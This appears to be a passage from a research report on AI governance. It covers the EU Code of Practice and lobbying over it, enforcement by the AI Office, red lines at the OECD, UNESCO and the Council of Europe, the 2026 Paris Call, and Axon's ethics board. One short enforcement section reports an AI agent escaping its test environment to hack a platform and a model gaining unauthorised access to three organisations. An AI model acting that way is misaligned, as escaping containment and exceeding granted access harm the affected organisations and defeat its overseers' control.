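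This is much stronger than the trade-off clause in the 2019 guidelines, because the provider has to set its criteria in advance and a regulator can read them. But the company still has a lot of discretion. Two providers could accept different levels of risk that their models will help someone make a biological weapon, and both could comply as long as they justified their criteria. The provider's judgement matters even more for risks that are not on the mandatory list. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 raised the question of what counted as foreseeable under the third draft, and told Corporate Europe Observatory: "It will be left up to the model providers to decide."

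Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, compared the 2019 guidelines, the AI Act and the Code, partly by coding which actors each text treats as responsible for governing AI. They conclude that large technology companies have become co-producers of the regulation that applies to them, particularly in managing systemic risk. Their study is good evidence of the role these documents give to companies, but it cannot show that companies secured that role by influencing the drafting.

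### Privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory based its investigation on the lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous. Over 1,000 parties expressed interest in the drafting, and nearly 400 organisations received approval to take part. Model providers could attend dedicated workshops with the working group chairs. The reported list of invited companies included 15 from the United States, nearly half the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI.

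The other 350 or so organisations could not attend these workshops. Sources said these organisations did not receive the minutes either, despite a commitment to share them. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society did not get its own workshop until after the third draft, when, according to van der Geest, officials told participants that only minor changes were still possible.

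In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. There were roughly ten other organisations for every company on the list, but a company with its own workshop could have influence without being in the majority. The paper in the German lobby register likewise describes the working groups as led by "members of civil society", although their leaders were experts appointed by the Commission.

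The investigators were campaigners with a clear position and relied partly on anonymous sources. Their account of the meetings is still believable because it is specific, the Commission could easily have corrected it, and other observers described similar privileges. In Tech Policy Press in June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati criticised bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and those companies' exclusive access to the latest version of the text. These accounts are fairly good evidence of unequal access. It is harder to say how much that access changed the text, especially as Google and Microsoft addressed the papers on discrimination to national governments, which was a separate route.

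The investigation also covered three consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, and Accenture had bought Intellera and worked with several model providers. The third was CEPS, the think tank that later analysed the consultation on prohibitions, and its corporate members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be politically problematic. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman.

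### Objections and replies

Some of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected before the Code was finished. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that they feared the Commission would water down the rules under pressure from US companies and the Trump administration. Members of the European Parliament complained that assessing several systemic risks had "suddenly become entirely voluntary" (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*). The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest at industry's influence. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would get even weaker without them.

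Some civil society groups were unhappy well before the third draft. ALLAI (2024), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, told the drafters in December 2024 that the first draft had "critical omissions". It also reminded them that the original consultation was about a code for "trustworthy" general-purpose AI.

The Commission did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory before publication. In February 2025, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence of the process, saying it could be seen as a compromise. The AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society, but the Commission did so while giving model providers direct access.

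Google, Microsoft and Meta argued that drafts of the code went beyond the AI Act and would hold back innovation. The first objection is a legal one and deserves an answer, because a code meant to help companies comply with a law should not add to that law's duties. The objection is weakest on fundamental rights, because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions them.

Opinions of the final text were less hostile. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that members of the Parliament had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He added that model providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code.

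### Who signed, and what signing changes

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which had objected strongly to the second draft, was not on the list.

Signing the Code gives a provider a way to show that it meets its obligations under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, which apply whether or not it signs. The European Commission expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that has not signed must demonstrate compliance in some other way, as xAI has to do for copyright and transparency. Adherence to the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose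 AI Models Published*, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, notes that the Code itself creates no legally binding obligations.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters "another way". If he is right, the Code has in practice become the standard even for companies that rejected it, and its list of mandatory risks matters more than its voluntary status suggests. The signatories also have a continuing say in how the Code works. They set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that first met on 30 January 2026, according to AIG (2026).

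### Enforcement at the end of 2026

The AI Office could not enforce these obligations during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

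The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Some questions concerned two incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

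Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times analysis summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

By early December 2026, the publicly reported steps were still requests for information, not fines. The Commission was also preparing procedural rules for fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft under which certain investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years.

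Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds copyright to the list. Neither description mentions discrimination or other risks to fundamental rights.

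## The OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe compared

The AI HLEG drafted prohibitions and then withdrew them. Three other international bodies wrote AI principles or rules in the same few years. The OECD seems never to have drafted a prohibition. At UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance appeared only after the experts had handed their draft to governments. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, started with a proposal for bans and moratoria and ended with a treaty that requires each country to consider whether it needs any.

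### The OECD never wrote a ban

The OECD had decided to produce principles before it chose its experts. Karine Perset, who works on AI at the OECD, told an Internet Governance Forum session that Japan encouraged the organisation to study AI and hold events about it after a G7 meeting in 2016, and that this work led to a broad consensus that the world needed "high-level principles" (IGF, *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital economy policy agreed to form an expert group. According to the OECD's background note, the group's task was to "scope principles to foster trust in and adoption of AI". The group could have proposed bans, but nobody had asked it to, and one of its two aims was to increase adoption of AI.

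The OECD's experts first met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a paper by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD. OECD slides show their work under two headings, "general principles" (such as inclusive growth, human values, transparency and accountability) and "operational principles" (on subjects such as design and development). A list of forbidden uses has no obvious place under either. By contrast, the AI HLEG's plan of October 2018 had a separate part for red lines.

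The group held its last meeting in Dubai in February 2019, in partnership with the World Government Summit (*AIGO expert group meeting in partnership with OECD*). On 22 May, the OECD's members adopted the Recommendation on AI. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the adherents as the 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The Recommendation has five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments, but does not list any prohibited uses of AI.

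Civil society proposed prohibitions early in the OECD's drafting. In October 2018, a month after the OECD's expert group first met, a coalition called The Public Voice released the Universal Guidelines for AI. Two of the twelve guidelines are bans. One forbids institutions to keep secret profiling systems, and the other forbids national governments to keep a general-purpose score on their citizens or residents, which the coalition called "unitary scoring". Another guideline requires an institution to shut down an AI system that it can no longer control. The other OECD experts almost certainly knew about the Guidelines, because the group included Marc Rotenberg, who headed EPIC, the US privacy organisation behind the coalition.

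No deletion is documented, however, and no public draft of the OECD principles is known to have contained either ban. The OECD later published the group's own account of its work, *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, which explains how the experts understood an AI system and its life cycle. But it is not a series of drafts, and it could easily have omitted a proposal that someone raised once and nobody took up.

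### Refusing a red line and removing one

When a group removes a red line from a draft, a researcher knows that someone in the group wanted it enough to write it down, and can date the change and ask the people who were present. If the red line never entered a draft, the researcher has no change to trace. At the OECD, Rotenberg may have proposed the two bans and been rejected by other members. He may also have thought it pointless to try, or thought that a set of principles was the wrong place for them. The OECD's mandate would be enough to explain the result even if nobody opposed a ban.

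This creates a bias in the evidence. Comparing drafts can reveal a dropped red line only if a body once wrote it down, so a body that never drafts a prohibition avoids the criticism. As a result, the AI HLEG has acquired a reputation for dropping red lines and the OECD has not. Yet the AI HLEG's final guidelines offer more protection on scoring than the OECD's, because they at least require a clear justification and a way for people to contest their scores.

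A proposal that a body ignores can also return later in a weaker form. When the OECD revised its Recommendation in May 2024, it added that people should, as appropriate, be able to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. The shutdown guideline of 2018 covered a similar subject, but it required an institution to end a system it could not control, while the OECD asks only that people be able to do so. Many others were calling for off switches by 2024, so the resemblance is poor evidence that the Guidelines influenced the revision. The revision contains nothing similar on secret profiling or general-purpose scores.

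### UNESCO's experts, May to September 2020

UNESCO left much better records of its drafting. Its Director-General appointed the independent experts in March 2020, choosing them for geographical balance. The pandemic kept them from meeting in person. They had a working document, UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), by 10 April and completed UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) on 15 May.

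The first version does not ban scoring people or mass surveillance. The experts said AI systems should respect privacy, with informed consent as one of the safeguards. They made one exclusion without exceptions, which was that no country should give an AI system legal personality, the status that allows a company to own property and to sue or be sued. This exclusion concerns the legal status of AI systems rather than their use, and it was still in the experts' next draft.

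The public consultation ran from June to August and was far larger than the AI HLEG's. UNESCO received more than 800 responses online, and about a thousand people took part in regional meetings and workshops. The consultation produced more than 50,000 comments in total. The experts then revised the text and finished UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) on 7 September.

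| Subject | Version of 15 May 2020 | Draft of 7 September 2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the document's core values | An AI method should not infringe them *excessively* | It should not infringe them | Stronger |
| Life-and-death decisions | No specific rule | A human should make the final decision | Stronger |
| Responsibility for an AI system | It *should* always be possible to trace it to a person or legal entity | It *must* always be possible | Stronger |
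| Access to code and data | Transparency does not usually include it | Transparency may require it if serious harm to human rights is foreseeable | Stronger |
| Certification | States should consider a scheme like the one for medical devices | States should consider "soft governance" such as certification, with no mention of medical devices | Weaker |
| Violence | AI should "avoid conflict and violence" | AI should promote peace | Weaker |
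| Conflicts between principles | Mentioned only for transparency | Trade-offs are "inevitable", but should not compromise other principles | Mixed |

Most of these changes strengthened the draft. The most interesting is that UNESCO removed "excessive", because the AI HLEG did the opposite in its passage on individual freedom, where it added adjectives and "surveillance" became "unjustified surveillance". Under UNESCO's May wording, a ministry could have admitted that its system infringed people's dignity but argued that the infringement was not excessive. The September wording rules out that argument, at least on paper.

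Still, the experts' draft did not ban any particular use of AI when it went to governments. The September draft's paragraph on proportionality ends with the rule on life-and-death decisions. The final Recommendation keeps that paragraph and adds the sentence on scoring and surveillance at the end.

### The sentence that governments accepted

From September 2020 the member states could comment in writing, and in 2021 they negotiated the text at an intergovernmental meeting held in two sessions. According to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021), around 300 participants represented 102 member states and 49 observers. The United States, which was not a member of UNESCO at the time, attended as an observer. On 25 June 2021 the meeting approved UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The governments' changes begin in the first line,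 where the experts' "profound and dynamic impact" of AI became "profound and dynamic positive and negative impacts".

UNESCO's General Conference, which has 193 member states, adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reported that the Recommendation bans using AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official who presented it, said such technologies are invasive and infringe human rights and fundamental freedoms.

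The sentence therefore entered after 7 September 2020, and most probably by 25 June 2021, when negotiations on the wording ended. Who proposed it is not established. Ramos did not name a country as the ban's target, and the Recommendation does not record which governments asked for which sentences. The idea may have come from a delegation, from UNESCO's own staff, or from one of the experts while written comments were being processed. Governments could have removed the sentence but kept it.

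UNESCO's ban on social scoring and mass surveillance is more accurately described as a late addition than as a red line that survived, as people sometimes call it, because it never had to get through the expert stage. That makes it more surprising, since states carry out most mass surveillance and one would expect them to be the first to object to a ban. China, which many Western commentators associate with social scoring, was a member of UNESCO and had issued its own AI ethics guidelines a little over a month before UNESCO adopted the ban.

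The ban on social scoring and mass surveillance may be in the UNESCO Recommendation mainly because it was easy to accept. The Recommendation is not legally binding, and although members have to report on what they have done about it, they face no penalty for doing nothing. It also does not define mass surveillance, so a government that films every street in its capital can reply that it is only looking for criminals. And because the ban appears in a paragraph about proportionality, a determined lawyer could argue that it forbids only disproportionate scoring.

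The wording is still stronger than anything the AI HLEG published on these subjects. It has no exception for consent or a legitimate purpose. It covers scoring by companies as well as governments, whereas the AI HLEG's "never" in December 2018 applied only to governments. Campaigners can quote the wording against any state that adopted it.

Some of those campaigners had worried about the whole exercise. In April 2021, between the experts' draft and the final text, Global Partners Digital (2021) warned that some people see ethics as a way to avoid their obligations under human rights law, or to discredit that law. It wanted the Recommendation firmly based on human rights. Wagner had made a similar complaint about the EU. The complaint is weaker when an ethics document forbids a practice outright, but it still applies, because a government could present mass surveillance as only a breach of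 ethical advice when it may already breach the right to privacy.

### The Council of Europe's experts propose bans

The Council of Europe aimed from the start for something closer to law. In September 2019 its member governments set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. The Council has published drafts of the committee's feasibility study from October and November 2020, along with the final version. It has also published every response to a 2021 consultation, in three alphabetical volumes alongside the analysis on its page *CAHAI Multi-Stakeholder Consultation*. With patience, a reader could trace individual sentences through this material, which is impossible for the AI HLEG's work before December 2018.

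The feasibility study uses the term "red lines", but it attaches a long list of conditions to them. *The Council of Europe’s Feasibility Study on AI*, a commentary on the site AI-Regulation.com, quotes the key passage. It works in steps:

1. A risk assessment, made for a specific context, finds that an application poses "significant" or unknown risks to human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
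2. Existing law offers no adequate way to reduce those risks.
3. States should then consider further regulation, or restrict the application to exceptional and controlled use.
4. Only "where essential" should they consider "a ban or moratorium (red lines)".

A moratorium is a ban for a limited time, or until some condition is met. Under this procedure, a government bans something only as a last resort, after weighing everything else, whereas a red line ordinarily makes that weighing unnecessary. So what might be called softening had partly happened before treaty negotiations began.

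CAHAI became more specific in its last paper, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2021), which it adopted at a meeting that ended on 2 December. According to another commentary on the same site, *The Council of Europe's recommendation for a legal framework on AI*, the committee proposed "a full or partial moratorium or ban" on some AI systems. It singled out for particular attention systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to identify people or infer their characteristics or emotions, especially where this leads to mass surveillance. It also singled out systems that score people to decide whether they get access to essential services. Before banning either kind, governments would still have had to find that the risk was unacceptable and that no milder measure would work.

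In its announcement *The CAHAI held its 6th and final plenary meeting*, the Council of Europe described the committee's paper as an outline of elements that could go into binding or non-binding instruments. A government that disliked a proposed ban could therefore suggest moving it to a later, voluntary document without openly rejecting the experts' advice.

### The treaty of 2024

A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the treaty from 2022 to 2024. The 46 member states took part, as did the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan.

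Civil society organisations had followed work on the treaty as observers, but in January 2023 Euractiv reported that only potential parties to the treaty could join the drafting group. According to Euractiv, the United States had asked for this because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to people who did not represent a country. The organisations could still comment on or object to the wording when the full committee met, but usually after governments had agreed on it among themselves.

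Diplomats often negotiate treaties in private, so the request was not unusual, but privacy makes it harder to find out why the text changed. Metzinger and Pachl attended the AI HLEG's discussions and could talk to journalists afterwards. The diplomats who drafted the treaty had instructions from their governments and much less freedom to talk to the press.

The Council of Europe adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Its only provision on bans is in Article 16, on managing risks, under which each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The provision omits the two kinds of system that CAHAI had singled out.

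Under the article on bans, each country first decides whether a use is incompatible with human rights, and then whether anything as strong as a ban is necessary. For example, a government that scores residents to decide who gets social housing could conclude that the scheme respects human rights, and would then have nothing further to assess. It could even conclude that the scheme violates human rights but that an appeals office is an appropriate measure. Other parties might protest, and the scheme might well break the European Convention on Human Rights, but the government would have done what the article requires.

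The treaty's provision is clearly less detailed than the 2021 paper, and it leaves the decision to the states it addresses, which is one of the most common forms of softening. The loss is small compared with the 2020 study, because CAHAI had asked states only to "consider" restrictions. The treaty also makes the assessment a legal duty, so a party that never carried it out would breach international law, whereas a government that ignores UNESCO's recommendation would not.

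### Private companies, security and ratification

The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the treaty's obligations directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures." In January 2024, Euractiv reported that the European Commission was preparing to resist a US-led attempt to exempt the private sector more broadly, so the final clause looks like a compromise between the two positions.

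Two countries that have both joined the treaty can regulate the same use of AI very differently. If a private employment agency rates job applicants with AI, one country may hold it to the treaty's rules on equality and oversight, while its neighbour may rely on a voluntary code. The treaty would cover a police force using the same software in both countries. This gap is large because companies develop and run most AI systems, though the treaty's object still obliges the second country to do something.

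Governments also kept their most sensitive uses of AI out of the Council of Europe treaty. It does not cover national defence, so it does not restrict autonomous weapons, which had been one of Metzinger and Bergmann's red lines. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. Governments conduct much of what UNESCO calls mass surveillance on national security grounds.

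The treaty binds only signatories that have ratified it, and it enters into force only after five have done so, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The United States and the EU were among the first to sign, which gives the treaty political weight but does not yet oblige either to carry out assessments.

### The Global Call and its deadline

The three bodies were mostly concerned with uses such as scoring and surveillance. At the summits governments have held since 2023 on the most advanced AI models, "red line" usually refers to a level of risk, such as that posed by a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. TVC News reported that governments and companies at the 2024 summit in Seoul left it to the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to define such red lines. In Paris the host, the French president Emmanuel Macron, gave a strongly pro-business message,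 and safety received much less attention than at the earlier meetings. A red line can therefore also disappear through postponement, as in Seoul, where nobody rejected the thresholds but participants left them to a later meeting whose hosts had other priorities.

In its September launch statement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. In the call itself, the campaign asks for "clear and verifiable" limits with robust enforcement. More than 300 prominent people and more than 90 organisations have since signed, according to the campaign's website. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation that helped to organise the appeal, wrote in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* that 145 professors at German universities had echoed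 it with a demand for binding safety rules. CeSIA would like an international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, to set common red lines and check that countries observe them.

By early December 2026, with less than a month left, governments had not reached such an agreement. Leaving the red lines unnamed probably made the appeal easier to sign, but it also meant that governments would have had to agree on both the limits and their enforcement in about fifteen months. The Council of Europe took more than two years to negotiate a treaty that names no prohibitions.

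### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that around 50 people joined by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

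In the declaration, developers promise to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. But the declaration sets no common limit on risk and names no capability or use as unacceptable. Stanciuc cites CeSIA's criticism that the declaration lacks teeth.

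It also has stronger and weaker wording on the same subject, much as the AI HLEG's first draft did on scoring. In one paragraph, all signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards and to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". A few lines later, the developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then again only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that did not want outsiders to test its next model would presumably cite the later passage.

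No earlier draft of the Paris Call appears to have become public, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether it once contained thresholds. The published copies differ slightly. In the French version and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the participants see an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out "verification".

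Judging by the time stamps, the Canadian page went online a little under an hour before the French one. Someone may therefore have added "verification" at the last moment, which would have made the text slightly stronger. An official in Ottawa may instead have worked from an old file or left the word out by accident. The difference matters little, because the word appears in a description of what participants agree is urgent and not in a commitment.

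The lists of signatories also differ. Canada's copy has six countries and ten companies. The Dutch copy, from the following day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration remains open to new endorsements.

A better comparison is with an appeal that the Paris Call cites, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported in September that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission were asking for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body. In the November declaration, developers accept outside testing where appropriate, and the signatories will explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" in sharing information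 about incidents. The September appeal was not a draft of the Paris text, so this is not a case of softening. Governments wrote the appeal to say what they wanted from companies, while the declaration needed the companies' signatures. The difference between the two texts gives some indication of what governments conceded to get those signatures.

### How much five cases can prove

| Text | Role of governments | How it was agreed | Legal force | Named prohibitions |
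|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI HLEG guidelines, 2019 | Commented on the draft | Consensus of the experts | None | Drafted, then withdrawn |
| OECD Recommendation, 2019 | Adopted it after expert advice | Agreement of all members | Political commitment only | None in any known draft |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Negotiated and adopted it | Formally a majority is enough | Not binding, but members must report | Scoring and mass surveillance, added after the experts' draft |
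| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Negotiated it without NGOs in the drafting group | Negotiation, then each state decides whether to join | Binding on states that ratify | None, only a duty to assess the need for bans |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Signed it alongside companies | Only those who agree sign | None | None |

Comparing the OECD with UNESCO gives only weak support to the theory that consensus rules keep prohibitions out of guidelines. The OECD needs the agreement of every member, while UNESCO's constitution lets a majority adopt a recommendation, and UNESCO's recommendation contains the ban. But in practice UNESCO's members also look for consensus, and no delegation seems to have insisted on a vote over the sentence.

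The table also partly fits the idea that governments accept plain prohibitions only when they aren't binding. UNESCO named two practices in a non-binding document, while the Council of Europe's binding treaty names none. But the AI HLEG's guidelines weren't binding either, and their red lines were still removed. The difference may be that the AI HLEG included companies that were supposed to follow the guidelines themselves, but with so few cases, one can nearly always find an extra factor that makes a theory fit.

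US influence is another possible explanation for why, of the three bodies, only UNESCO named forbidden uses. The United States had a say in the OECD's decision and in the treaty negotiations, but was only an observer at UNESCO. Euractiv's reports on the treaty make this a reasonable suspicion, but they concern NGO access and the treatment of companies, not Article 16. European governments also have their own reasons to avoid limits on surveillance.

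The table's five cases are too few to separate the effects of four features (the share of company members, the role of governments, the decision rule and the legal force). Even if each feature could take only two values, there would be 16 possible combinations, and no two of the cases differ in just one feature. The cases also influenced one another. UNESCO's experts cited both the AI HLEG's guidelines and the OECD's Recommendation in their preamble. By the time governments negotiated the text in the spring of 2021, the European Commission had proposed a law that would ban some social scoring. Delegates may have accepted the sentence simply because the idea had become respectable since 2019.

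UNESCO's Recommendation alone shows that prohibitions do not always weaken when a text passes from experts to governments. The written comments that member states sent UNESCO in late 2020 would be the best place to look for the reason, since they might show who first asked for the ban and who, if anyone, objected.

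## Case reports from corporate ethics boards

A company that sets up its own ethics board makes the final decisions, as governments did with the experts' draft at UNESCO. It chooses the members, decides which products they review, and can ignore or dissolve the board when it likes. The European Commission also appointed the AI HLEG, but the Commission had to follow published rules, whereas a company usually has to follow only its own.

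A company board does have one advantage over the AI HLEG, which could only hope that organisations would follow its guidelines. The board is much closer to the decision and can stop a product by convincing one chief executive.

A prohibition can also fail at a company without anyone weakening a draft. The company may overrule its advisers, launch something without asking them, or publish a prohibition and withdraw it years later. Comparing drafts would not reveal any of this, though anyone with a saved copy of the published prohibition can see that it was withdrawn.

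### Axon's promise on face matching

Axon, the Arizona company that makes Tasers, is the largest producer of police body cameras in the United States. It launched an AI ethics board in April 2018 while it was considering face recognition for its cameras. *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology* (Segarra, 2018) reported this on the day of the board's first meeting.

That same day, the digital-rights organisation EFF (2018) and 41 other groups sent the board an open letter urging it to draw a red line by declaring some products "categorically unethical to deploy". Their chief example was real-time face recognition on live video from body cameras, which they wanted Axon never to offer or enable.

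The board answered in June 2019, after a year of meetings and research. According to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*, the members found face recognition not yet reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and were particularly worried that it performed unequally across races and genders. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, ran the board's meetings, and the centre's founder, Barry Friedman, was a board member.

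This refusal was conditional and much weaker than what the 42 groups had asked for. If a technology is kept off cameras because it is unreliable, that reason no longer applies once the technology improves. The members knew this and, according to the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*, had begun to discuss whether face recognition on body cameras could ever be ethical, but left the question for later. No known draft contained a categorical ban, so this is better described as a red line that outsiders proposed and the board did not adopt.

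The board set conditions for any future use of face recognition. It would not endorse a version that users could completely customise, and it did not want any jurisdiction to adopt the technology without an open, democratic process involving the public (Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*).

Axon accepted the advice, but its promise was narrower than the recommendation. The board had asked the company to commit to not developing face-matching products. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, promised only not to commercialise them on body cameras "at this time", in a statement quoted by Complex. Axon could keep that promise while still developing the products in a laboratory. The narrower wording may not have been a deliberate tactic, because the board itself had suggested that Axon look into reducing bias in the algorithms.

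The promise also covered only face matching, which compares a face with photos in a database. According to Government Technology's *Axon Decides Against Facial Recognition for Body Cameras*, the board distinguished this from detecting that a face is present and from finding the same face again in a video. The distinction was sensible because police need face detection to blur bystanders before they release a recording, and a ban on everything called "face recognition" might have prevented that.

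### The vote against the drone

The board's next well-documented dispute concerned Project ION, a Taser that Axon wanted to mount on drones or robots. After studying it for more than a year, the members voted 8 to 4 in May 2022 against even a pilot.

According to the resignation statement quoted by AI News, police in the pilot would have used the drone only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. Four members evidently thought this worth testing, understandably, since a person is more likely to survive being shocked than being shot. The majority's reasons became public only later, in a report that the former members published with the Policing Project.

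On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. About a week later, Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones for schools. "Now is the time to make this technology a reality," he wrote on Twitter (Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*). He compared the drones to sprinklers installed in a building in case of fire.

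Axon had therefore overruled its board's advice against developing the weapon and had never asked for its advice on putting the weapon in schools. The Markup (2023) confirms that in more than a year of work the board had not considered any use against mass shootings. Unlike the pilot, the school plan also included a ring of surveillance cameras around each possible target, streaming in real time.

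Members of Axon's AI ethics board heard about the company's plan for Taser-equipped drones before the public did, and "pleaded with the company to pull back", according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Nine of them resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that for a time they had seen their influence in some of Axon's decisions. In their press release, the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), they said Axon had "bypassed" its commitment to consult them.

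The numbers reveal something about their motives. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine who resigned had presumably been willing to test the drone. That member can hardly have left over the principle of arming drones, and more likely objected to the school plan or to the way Axon announced it. (The Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) counts 13 members, but the vote and the former members' own report both point to 12.)

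Smith replied that the announcement was meant to start a public conversation. He called it unfortunate that some members had withdrawn before Axon "had a chance to address their technical questions", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Friedman answered that this supposedly necessary dialogue "was really just jumping over the head of the board". Smith had a point, since twelve advisers are no substitute for public debate about weapons in schools. But he could have asked the board first, and it was odd to open a debate about whether to build the Taser drone by announcing that Axon was building it.

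Axon stopped work on the drone but called this a pause and did not promise to leave drones unarmed. When the former members published their reasons for the vote, they wrote that the company was still pushing for armed drones. The Markup reported that by September 2023 Axon had also bought a maker of military drones.

Unlike the AI HLEG, Axon's board decided by a vote, with a clear majority. Its advice was therefore firmer than anything the EU group published about its red lines, but no more binding. The resignations probably had more effect than the vote, since Axon announced the school plan despite the vote and halted it only amid the protests.

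The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) has a section on the importance of not unnecessarily limiting the scope of the board's input. Three years before the school announcement, members had seen that a company can avoid unwelcome advice by limiting what it asks the board.

### Face recognition in Edmonton

Six years after the "at this time" wording, police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition on 3 December 2025. Up to 50 officers took part, and the force was the first in the world to try the system, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025).

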